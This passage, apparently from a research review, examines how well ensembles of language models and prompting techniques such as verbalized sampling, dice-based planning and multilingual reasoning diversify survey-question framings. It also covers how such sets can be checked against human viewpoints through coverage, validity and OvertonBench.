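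Choosing models from different companies barely helped in this test. The correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judging set-ups checked labels for products in online shops. The correlation there was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

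These tasks have right answers, so the figures do not apply to slant in survey questions. To measure the correlation for slant, researchers would need to have several models write questions on many topics and random groups of people answer them.

The formula also doesn't measure how many viewpoints an ensemble covers. Sixteen models could all write only about accidents, some more alarmingly than others. If those differences were random, the formula would count the models as sixteen independent ones, but the effective number of viewpoints would be one. A single model that wrote equally often about accidents, the economy and government power would cover three.

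### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that different models write similar things. The study tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times. A program then scored how similar the responses were in meaning, giving identical responses a score of 1.

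When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a phone case. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses of 25 models formed two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

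In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute both the example and the comparison with unrelated requests. They obtained the original responses of 43 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the responses and weaving in only 3.3 percent. In 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, a river appeared in 80.5 percent. In both sets, the remaining responses used many different, rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

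One dominant idea with a long tail is better for a designer than only two ideas, because the designer can still find the rarer framings. But much of the tail came from responses that offered several metaphors. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when every metaphor in the new responses was counted, but 1.9 among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor.

The second dispute is about what counts as similar. Two responses to unrelated requests share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two answers to the same request will look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious on both points, calling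 the groups "visually prominent regions" and the unrelated requests only a reference for the scale.

Part of the effect remained under the stricter comparison. In the original study, pairs of responses had similarity scores above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, but both responses in each pair came from the same model. Average similarity between different models is as low as 0.71, about the same as for two different ideas. The scores are therefore much better evidence that one model repeats itself than that different models share ideas.

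Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request, which came from about eight models on average. If no two models wrote alike, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if all 25 models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22, so the result lies between the two extremes. They also note that the original study had no human responses, and a group of human writers might favour the river too.

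### Are models more alike than people?

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compares model answers with human ones. The study used 390 open-ended prompts, in 13 languages, that volunteers had already answered. The researchers had 23 models with downloadable weights answer each prompt 50 times.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
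|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

On this measure, switching to a different model closes slightly more than half the gap between one model and a group of people. Different models were still more alike than different people in all of the 13 languages except Basque. Eight pairs of models differed more than people did, and each pair included one of two very small models whose writing outside English often broke down.

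The human baseline uses only about three answers per prompt. The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues repeated the same-model comparison with shortened texts and found almost the same gap, but they did not do this for the comparison between different models.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. *Oak* made up 95 percent of the answers for trees. In 28 of the categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

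Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second one. When models were asked for a condiment, 91 percent of the answers other than *ketchup* were *mustard*. An ensemble could fail in a similar way if most models wrote about accidents and nearly all the others wrote about the economy.

Naming a tree is a very different task from framing a value question, and answers varied much more in some categories than in others. They varied most for virtues, where the most common answer, *honesty*, made up only 23 percent. The census may therefore exaggerate how much models would agree about values. Its results also suggest which models to include in an ensemble. The big companies' heavily tuned assistants gave the most predictable answers, while lightly tuned models and models modified by hobbyists gave the least predictable ones. Of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4, 32 percent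 were ones that no other model gave. In a sample of 22 of these answers, 15 were valid, so a designer who includes such models has to discard more bad questions.

### Sixteen models and fifteen therapy cases

The closest test of an ensemble on questions without a single right answer comes from psychotherapy. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave 15 invented cases in Spanish, written by a psychotherapist on the team, to sixteen models from ten families. Each case described a client with depression, trauma, substance abuse or relationship conflict but gave no diagnosis. The models had to interpret each case in 600 to 800 words, as an experienced supervisor would for a junior therapist. They could choose from ten schools of therapy, such as cognitive-behavioural or psychodynamic, and were told to commit to a view instead of giving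 a neutral consensus.

The models worked separately and interpreted every case 30 times, with the ten schools in varying order. Excluding missing and garbled texts left 7,082 interpretations. The researchers used the Vendi Score to estimate how many distinct interpretations each set of sixteen contained. The scores averaged 1.69, ranging from 1.52 to 1.91, compared with an average of 1.43 for sixteen interpretations by one model.

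The difference of 0.26 probably understates how much the other models add. The texts in each sixteen-model set came from prompts that listed the schools in the same order, while the single model's texts came from prompts that listed them in different orders, which may have made its texts more varied.

The score also depends on how similar the program rates texts that express different ideas. The models' interpretations had an average similarity of about 0.90. Sixteen texts that all expressed different ideas but had a similarity of 0.70, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, would have a Vendi Score of about 3.9, not 16. The two studies set up their measurements differently, so 3.9 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 1.69 is less extreme than it sounds.

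The models' choices of school provide a check that does not depend on text similarity. On average, about 69 percent of the models in a set, or roughly 11 of 16, chose the same school. The effective number of schools would be 1.9 if the other five all chose the same second school, and 3.1 if each chose a different one. Sixteen models therefore typically covered the equivalent of two or three schools out of ten.

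Vega-Barbas and colleagues expected the seven cases that allowed several interpretations to produce more variety, but those cases scored 1.68 on average, compared with 1.70 for the other eight. Either the score doesn't capture this kind of variety or the cases were not as open as their author intended. The researchers could not tell which, because no one else had rated how open the cases were.

### Which model disagrees most?

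Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that the model that differs most from the others, which a designer might use as a source of minority viewpoints, changes with the group of models compared. In an earlier test with three models, GPT-4o differed most in 67 percent of the sets. Among the sixteen models, it did so in only 20 percent, behind Ministral 14B at 35 percent and Llama 3.3 70B at 28 percent.

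The reason lies in how the researchers measured disagreement:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between two models' texts, so a model's score depends on which other models are present. Suppose models A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.8 to both. C then differs most, with a score of 0.20 against 0.15 for A and B. If a fourth model is added with similarities of 0.7 to A and B and 0.8 to C, it scores 0.27 and the other three all score 0.20, so C no longer stands out even though its texts haven't changed.

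A model's size did not predict how much it differed either. The smaller model differed more in the Claude and Mistral pairs, while the larger one differed more in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs. A high score doesn't show that a model has a useful minority view, because its texts could be worse or of an unusual length.

Therapy cases resemble value questions in that informed people can interpret the same facts differently and no answer key settles the matter. But there are several reasons not to apply the 1.69 figure to survey questions. Therapists share a technical vocabulary, which makes texts about the same client look alike, and all the texts followed the same structure. The models also had to choose the school of therapy they found most informative, while a designer would ask for many framings. And political questions have opposing sides, on which models such as Grok sometimes differ from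 the rest. Still, the study shows that a designer can't assume sixteen models will bring anything close to sixteen viewpoints.

### Giving each model a different consideration

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, make a mathematical case for mixing models. They measure variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen texts, where difference is 1 minus similarity. If *K* models each write the same number of texts, two random texts come from the same model with probability 1/*K*, so the variety of the mixture is

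$$\delta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{K}\,w + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) b$$

Here *w* is the average difference between two texts by the same model and *b* is the average difference between texts by different models. The mixture is more varied than its average member if *b* is larger than *w*. The argument assumes that this is true, meaning that a model's texts resemble each other more than they resemble other models' texts.

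Davey and colleagues' figures satisfy the assumption, with *w* = 0.143 and *b* = 0.250. One model then has a variety of 0.143, four have 0.223 and sixteen have 0.243. Four models provide three-quarters of the possible gain, and adding more could not raise variety above 0.250, compared with 0.343 for people. The assumption can fail, since Jiang and colleagues found that responses from different models were sometimes more alike than responses from the same one. Even when it holds, the proof guarantees only that the mixture is more varied than its average member, so one unusually varied model could still be more varied than the mixture.

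Tripto and colleagues also gave the models different things to write about. They collected more than 2 million human comments on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos, most of them about news, popular culture or technology. A program grouped the comments on each video into eight or nine "aspects", such as technical comparisons or jokes in a video about a phone. The researchers then compared four ways of generating comments with up to about 15 models per video, out of a total of 35:

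- one model without aspects
- one model that wrote about each aspect in turn
- several models without aspects
- several models, each of which wrote about one aspect

Combining several models with aspects made the comments substantially more varied and closer to the human ones. For one video game trailer, a single model kept praising its quality and missed whole groups of human comments. The combined method also covered the game's features and players' in-jokes. Human comments were still more diverse overall.

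In the main experiment, the aspects came from the human comments that the models were supposed to match, which gave the method an advantage. Tripto and colleagues therefore ran another test on newer videos, for which a model proposed the aspects. A designer who relies on a model to propose aspects may get a list with the same gaps as the model's default framings. Asking residents for their concerns before drafting the questions would be closer to the main experiment.

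Assigning considerations also corrects a skew that all the models share, which mixing models cannot do. In the earlier example about powerful AI systems, 70 percent of a model's questions concerned accidents, and the effective number of considerations was 2.2. Four models with that same distribution would together still score 2.2. A designer who assigned a third of the questions to each of the three considerations would get 3, even with one model. Different models could still add variety in how they write about each consideration.

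### Do debates between models help?

A designer could also let the models discuss the topic before collecting their outputs, but their views may converge. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had a model play them in debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant had only the instruction "You are an American", so that it would show the model's default view. After each round, all three rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

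The default participant's ratings stayed about the same, while the partisans' ratings moved toward those ratings. On every topic except illegal immigration, the default view was closer to the Democrat's, so the Republican moved the most. The partisans drifted toward the default view even when the default participant was absent. Two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate, whereas people in an experiment in England became more polarised after discussing policy with their own side.

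To test whether the model's own view caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues further trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican. The model's default view moved to the right, and the characters moved with it, even though their descriptions were unchanged. This is strong evidence of a causal link. But the models date from 2023, and all the participants in a debate ran on the same model, so the study did not test a mix of different models.

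Newer models behave less uniformly. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that the best description of how agents' opinions moved depended on the model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 moved toward the group's average but stayed partly anchored to their starting positions. Agents on Gemini 3.7 Flash drifted toward a common point, and those on Claude Sonnet 5 moved toward the extremes. When agents with firmly assigned positions heard nothing from the others, they all stayed on their own side. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that for some model families, opinions left the range of the starting positions, which compromise would not explain. For example, a debate between agents at 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale could end at 9.

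Mixing different agents can make a biased consensus less likely. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), groups locked into such a consensus when the agents had individual biases and tended to conform, and more varied groups did so less. But *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied groups of agents proposing ideas, attributes the loss of variety mainly to how the agents are connected and influence one another. It also found that agents with different assigned roles could still reach a false consensus. A designer who wants a wide range of framings should therefore have the models write their questions separately and combine them only afterwards.

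## Which prompts widen the range of framings?

Asking a model once for a long list of different framings usually gives a wider range than asking many times for one framing, even if the separate requests use a higher temperature. In recent tests, the widest range came from having the model list its options at each stage of planning and rolling dice to select among them. Asking a model to speak for particular groups can raise concerns that a designer has missed, but models tend to caricature those groups. Most of these methods draw on a list of considerations, and if a model writes that list, its slant can affect the framings again. The evidence comes mainly from poems, stories and ordinary chatbot requests, so it is uncertain how much these methods would widen the range for survey questions.

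### Why a higher temperature adds noise before ideas

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability *p*. Raising the temperature *T* above 1 flattens these probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why flattening a model's token probabilities often produces nonsense before it produces new ideas. In the models they tested, a few sensible tokens had most of the probability. The other sensible tokens were in a long tail, among many more senseless ones. Each senseless token is very unlikely, but together they gain a lot of probability when the distribution flattens.

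Suppose a model assigns 94 percent probability to its most likely token, 1 percent to each of five sensible alternatives, and the last 1 percent to 1,000 nonsensical tokens combined.

| Temperature | Favourite | Five sensible alternatives | 1,000 senseless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 21% | 11% | 68% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 almost triples the share of sensible alternatives, but it multiplies the share of senseless tokens by 28. After ten such steps, about 4 percent of texts would contain no senseless token, compared with about 90 percent at a temperature of 1.

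Many programs limit senseless output by sampling only from the most likely tokens, for instance the top 20. This works poorly when some senseless tokens rank above sensible ones, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues often found. They therefore had another model judge which tokens could lead to a sensible text, and restricted the first two tokens to those. The average diversity score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff, although scores varied widely. So the model could begin in other sensible ways, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them.

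Very high temperatures do little good. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested temperatures of 3 and 5 with an open OpenAI model, kept only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens, and counted only good-quality responses. The Vendi Score rose from 2.4 to at most 3.5 for chatbot requests but fell from 5.3 to 3.1 or less for stories. Moderate increases are safer, and Zhang and colleagues found that they can add to the gains from a better prompt. But some services don't let users change the temperature, as with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when the model reasons before answering.

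### Asking for many answers at once

When a model gets the same request ten times, it starts afresh each time and tends to return to its most likely answer. When a single request asks for ten framings, the model can see the earlier ones as it writes and avoid repeating them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the two approaches and got the most varied sets by asking for all the answers in one prompt. A list also costs less than separate requests, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality drops when the list gets too long.

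Zhang and colleagues proposed a refinement called verbalized sampling, in which the model also states how likely each answer is. It works as follows:

1. The designer asks for five possible responses, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample from the full range of possible responses.
2. To get more unusual responses, the designer asks only for ones with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10.
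3. The designer repeats the request until there are enough responses. Six requests give 30.
4. The designer keeps all the responses or, if one is enough, picks one at random or according to the stated probabilities.

The explanation starts from typicality bias, the judges' preference for familiar text, which pushes a tuned model toward the most typical answer to any request. That answer depends on the request. It is one well-known joke if the prompt asks for "a joke about coffee", but if the prompt asks for five jokes with probabilities, it should be a range of jokes similar to the range in the model's original training text. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. The stated probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a public collection of training text, whereas plain requests kept producing California and Texas.

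Even if the method matched the training text perfectly, it could give one framing more questions than a survey designer wants. If 70 percent of the writing about approving AI systems concerned accidents, so would 70 percent of the questions. The designer can use the method to find framings, but should decide separately how many questions each one gets.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Larger models gained more, and smaller ones lost some quality. Human raters also compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

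| Task | One text per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, the probabilities added about 0.3 points.

A larger test with newer models favours plain lists. Geng and colleagues collected 256 responses per request with each of several methods, then calculated how many responses their own dice-based method needed to match each one's range. The table gives approximate numbers for Claude Opus 4.8 on chatbot requests.

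| Method used for 256 responses | Responses needed with the dice method |
|---|---|
| Plain lists | 55 |
| A random persona for each response | 23 |
| Verbalized sampling | 12 |
| A random string of characters as inspiration | 7 |

Geng and colleagues suggest two reasons why plain lists beat verbalized sampling here but not in the original study. They tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per request, while earlier studies collected about 8 to 32. Verbalized sampling may therefore still work better for small sets, and a designer who needs 20 framings could easily try both.

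A model's stated probabilities may predict people's answers better than its repeated answers do. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro either answered questions ten times or stated how it expected people's answers to be distributed. The stated distribution was closer to the real one than the ten answers were in the vast majority of experiments.

### Letting dice choose

In the dice method, the model first names the decisions that shape a text. For a survey question, these might be whose interests to mention, which value to appeal to and how far ahead to look. The model lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. For each later decision, the model lists options that fit the earlier choices, and the generator picks again. The model then writes the question. If the generator picks patients, for instance, the model might next list the speed of new treatments and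 the privacy of medical records, which might not appear in a general list.

Choosing with dice matters because models are bad at choosing randomly. When Geng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 choose from its own lists, its diversity score on chatbot requests fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because it favoured options near the middle.

The method takes more work per response. With five decisions, the model has to name the decisions, list options for each, propose complete plans and write the text, so 55 responses may take more computation than 256 from plain lists. The dice also give every listed option the same chance, so they don't correct a lopsided list. If eight of ten options favour regulation, about 80 percent of the questions will too.

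### Do more varied texts contain more ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether small changes to a prompt produce new ideas or only more varied text. They had 15 models write metaphors on 12 topics, with 50 responses to each of six prompts. The plain prompt just asked for a metaphor. The other five made these changes:

- adding the word "creative"
- asking for something original and memorable, without clichés
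- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling the model to work out what most models would write and do something else

All five prompts increased the measured differences between texts, and the poet prompt had the largest effect. The score for how many independent directions the texts vary in rose from 44 to 120 for all models together, and from 17 to 29 on average within one model.

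The number of ideas barely changed. When a language model labelled the main idea of each response, the effective number was 3.34 for the plain prompt and 3.99 for the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among responses with a clear main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. In a survey, that drop alone could change the pooled result. However, the stronger prompts also raised the share of responses that the labeller could not classify from 20 percent to around 40 percent, so both results are uncertain.

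### Prompting in several languages

A designer can also translate the request and collect answers in several languages. In a variation on this, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had the model reason in another language but answer in English. They started the model's reasoning with a short phrase in the chosen language.

In 15 responses to the same request, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers when it always reasoned in English, and about 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language each time. Reasoning in a language other than English lowered the average quality score by only one or two points out of 100.

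The researchers also had four models answer multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey 15 times. In the table, a score of 0 means that the model gave the same answer every time, and 100 means that it gave all the options equally often.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Higher temperature | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
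| Request for novel answers | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Question translated into 15 languages | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Reasoning in many languages did best for three of the four models, but asking for novel answers worked better for Qwen3-32B. A model that answered at random would score 100, so a higher score does not prove that the answers reflect more of the values people hold.

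Ordinary chatbots don't let users write the start of the model's reasoning, but anyone can translate a prompt. However, a model's political lean varies with the language, so adding languages can offset part of a lean or introduce another one. Translated prompts may also bring up some concerns that don't matter to the people the survey is for.

### Speaking for people who are absent

A designer can assign a viewpoint to each framing rather than rely on varied prompts to produce new viewpoints. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, did this on a small scale. When a model reworded one request at a time, it kept using the same stock opening, so the researchers asked for six versions at once and gave each a different framing from a menu.

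In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used a model to propose the viewpoints as well. They tested their tool at a university assembly where 19 student volunteers discussed how to make the campus more sustainable. Most of the students already cared about the issue. The tool transcribed each group's discussion and generated three fictional people who were not in the room but would be affected by the decisions. Each had a short biography, objections to what the group had said and a list of points the group had missed. One was a local business owner who thought the students had ignored costs.

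The students strongly agreed that the tool started new discussions about missing perspectives. Two groups added questions about small businesses to those they recommended for an expert panel. But students found the model's questions less useful, because they were often too general or repeated the group's own. One student feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested presenting the missing points without the invented people.

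There was no comparison group, so a facilitator with a prepared list of affected people might have done just as well. Local business owners and campus maintenance staff also came up repeatedly, which suggests that the model drew its examples of missing people from a fairly narrow range.

### Do models caricature the groups they speak for?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. They compared the models' answers for 16 identities with answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating that group. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders'. Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began its opinion on immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see images of crowds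 at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text that names a group is often written about the group rather than by its members.

Later studies also found exaggeration. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation among simulated Americans. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that two of five models gave opinions that were further from the real groups' opinions than random answers would be. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts such as "You are a Republican" produced much less varied answers than people gave.

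Simulating one person at a time may contribute to the narrow range of framings. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) had models predict how people use websites. A single prompt describing a whole population produced more varied and more human-like answers than simulating people individually.

Exaggeration does less harm in a set of framings than in a simulated poll, because the designer wants clear contrasts and will ask real people for the answers. The greater danger is a framing that no member of the group would recognise, like the one about images of the border. A designer can reduce this risk by assigning considerations instead of identities. The prompt "Write about what approval would cost a small company" is less likely to produce stereotypes than "You are a small business owner". Assigning aspects of a topic also made model-written comments on videos more varied, without any invented people.

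### One neutral question or several one-sided ones?

A single neutral question can't show how much support changes between framings. Its omissions are also harder to notice than the slant of an openly one-sided question. However, in the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a neutral instruction did reduce the slant that readers saw.

One-sided questions have to be equally strong. In earlier tests, models wrote milder right-leaning texts than left-leaning ones and often added counterarguments nobody had asked for. Suppose that, as in the earlier example about approving powerful AI systems, support is 62 percent under a strong framing about accidents and 41 percent under a strong framing about government power, an average of 51.5 percent. If the model makes the government power framing milder, support under it might be 46 percent, which would raise the average to 54 percent even though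 the set still contains one question for each side.

The designer also has to assign the versions at random and publish all of them, since a respondent who sees only one could fairly call it biased. Adding a neutral version gives a point of comparison. No study has compared the two approaches with model-written questions, but the one-sided set is the better design for finding out how opinion depends on framing.

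### A worked example

The following invented example shows how a designer might build such a set for the question "Should companies need government approval before they release a powerful AI system?"

The designer first lists the affected groups and their values without using a model. This list includes patients waiting for new treatments and citizens who distrust government power. The designer then asks a model for a list, which includes people hurt in accidents, crime victims, workers, people whom AI systems treat unfairly, new companies and volunteer developers.

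Four of the six considerations in the model's list favour approval, and the other two both concern the cost of applying. The model's slant can do the most harm at this step because later steps can improve the wording of considerations but will not reliably add missing ones. The designer's own list therefore comes first, and it helps to ask real supporters and opponents for theirs.

Next, the model writes one framing for each entry, with the same instructions every time. Each framing is one sentence with no counterargument, followed by the same question and answer options. The lean can return at this step if one side's framings are worded more strongly, for example if accidents "will" happen but delays only "might".

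The designer then asks the model for the strongest reply a committed opponent of each framing would give. In reply to the framing about accidents, the model writes that officials may miss dangers and give people false confidence, a consideration that was on neither list. A model can write a weak reply for the side it is slanted against, so someone from that side should edit it.

To remove duplicates, the designer checks whether a reasonable person could find one framing convincing and the other not. The framings about new companies and volunteer developers fail this test, because both rest on the claim that large companies can bear the cost more easily, so the designer merges them. Accidents and crime stay separate, since a person might trust companies to prevent accidents and still worry about criminals. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is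 meaningful only once the people concerned have said which differences count. If that choice is left to the model, it could merge cost, delay and government power into "innovation" while keeping four kinds of harm separate.

Finally, the designer labels each framing with its value, its side and where it came from:

| Value | Framing | Side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A powerful AI system could injure people if its developer has not tested it properly. | For | Model |
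| Protection from crime | Criminals could use a powerful AI system to attack hospitals and banks. | For | Model |
| Secure work | Approval could give workers time to prepare for systems that change their jobs. | For | Model |
| Fair treatment | Officials could check whether a system treats some people unfairly before its release. | For | Model |
| Fair competition | Large companies can afford a long approval process, but new developers may not. | Against | Model |
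| Health | Waiting for approval could delay systems that help doctors find treatments. | Against | Designer |
| Freedom | Approval would let officials decide which AI systems people may build. | Against | Designer |
| Competent government | Officials may miss dangers, and their approval could make people trust an unsafe system. | Against | Opponent's reply |

Suppose that support averages 60 percent under the framings for approval and 44 percent under those against it. The full set gives a pooled result of 52 percent. The model's original list, after merging, has four framings for approval and one against, and gives

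$$\frac{4 \times 60 + 44}{5} = 56.8 \text{ percent}$$

The choice of list alone changes the result by almost five points. The labels can also be slanted. A model might label a framing it agrees with as neutral, for instance, so people from both sides should assign the labels. If the designer publishes the labels with the results, readers can recalculate the total with different weights.

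## How can a set of model-written framings be checked?

A designer can check a set of framings by comparing it with the viewpoints people hold. In recent tests, most of what models wrote fell within the range of human answers but left much of that range uncovered. Models can help match framings to a list of viewpoints, but they often miscount distinct opinions and under-represent minority views in summaries, so they should not be the only check. People can also write framings, reviewers from opposing sides can check the set, and respondents can answer the questions in a randomised pilot. There is little direct evidence on how well these checks work for model-written survey questions.

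### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two measures. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that a model's set includes, and validity is the share of the set that people really hold:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

Here *H* is the reference set of human viewpoints, *M* is the model's set, and *M* ∩ *H* contains the viewpoints that appear in both.

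Suppose people in a reference group express ten viewpoints on whether companies should need approval to release a powerful AI system. A model offers eight, and six of them match the group's. The model missed four of the group's ten viewpoints, so coverage is 6/10, or 60 percent. Two of the model's eight were expressed by nobody in the group, so validity is 6/8, or 75 percent.

Either measure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. If the model adds twelve more viewpoints and two of them match, coverage rises to 80 percent but validity falls to 40 percent. A set with a single obvious framing would have 100 percent validity but 10 percent coverage. The designer also has to merge paraphrases before counting, because one popular argument worded five ways could otherwise raise validity.

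A diverse set of framings can fail the tests of both coverage and validity. Suppose the model's eight framings are all different and equally common, so the effective number is 8, but only two match something people believe. Coverage is then 20 percent and validity 25 percent. The effective number is still high because it is calculated only from the model's framings, without comparing them with what people believe.

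A framing with low validity can still be worth keeping, because it may raise a true and relevant consideration that nobody in a small reference group thought of, such as the risk that official approval makes people trust an unsafe system. The designer could label such a framing as new, so that readers don't mistake it for an existing public concern.

### Who decides what counts as a viewpoint?

Both scores depend on how somebody divides opinion into viewpoints. Suppose four of the six matches in the example concern different kinds of harm, and whoever builds the reference set merges them into one. The reference set now has seven viewpoints, and the model offers five, of which three match. Coverage falls from 60 to 43 percent and validity from 75 to 60 percent, although neither public opinion nor the model has changed. A company testing its own model could raise its score by splitting up the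 viewpoints the model covers well.

The result of a check also depends on whether it compares single topics or whole perspectives. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews by people and models. When Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote as different personas, its reviews covered 98 percent of the topics in the human reviews. All the models did considerably worse on perspectives, meaning the combinations of topics that occur together in a review. A set of survey framings could likewise mention safety and freedom separately but miss the view of people who want strict safety rules because they distrust both companies and governments.

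Wu and Bodhwani point out that people also can't choose a viewpoint nobody offers them. Even a large, representative group will produce a narrow reference set if it votes on a narrow list. Whoever writes the list therefore has some of the survey writer's power.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether a model's answer represented them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant. The other 45 are about subjects such as family, religion and work.

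The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant did the following for three questions:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers by eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

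A program then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated the answer at least 4 on average. On gun control, for example, the program found six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. The two groups included about 66 percent of the participants, so o4-mini scores 0.66 when groups are weighted by size.

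The table shows average coverage, adjusted for differences between questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Over all the questions, only Gemma differed significantly from the average, so the ranking of the other models means little. Pooling the models' answers raised the score more than switching between models did. The score rose to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight answers represented it, but this still left out almost a third of the viewpoints.

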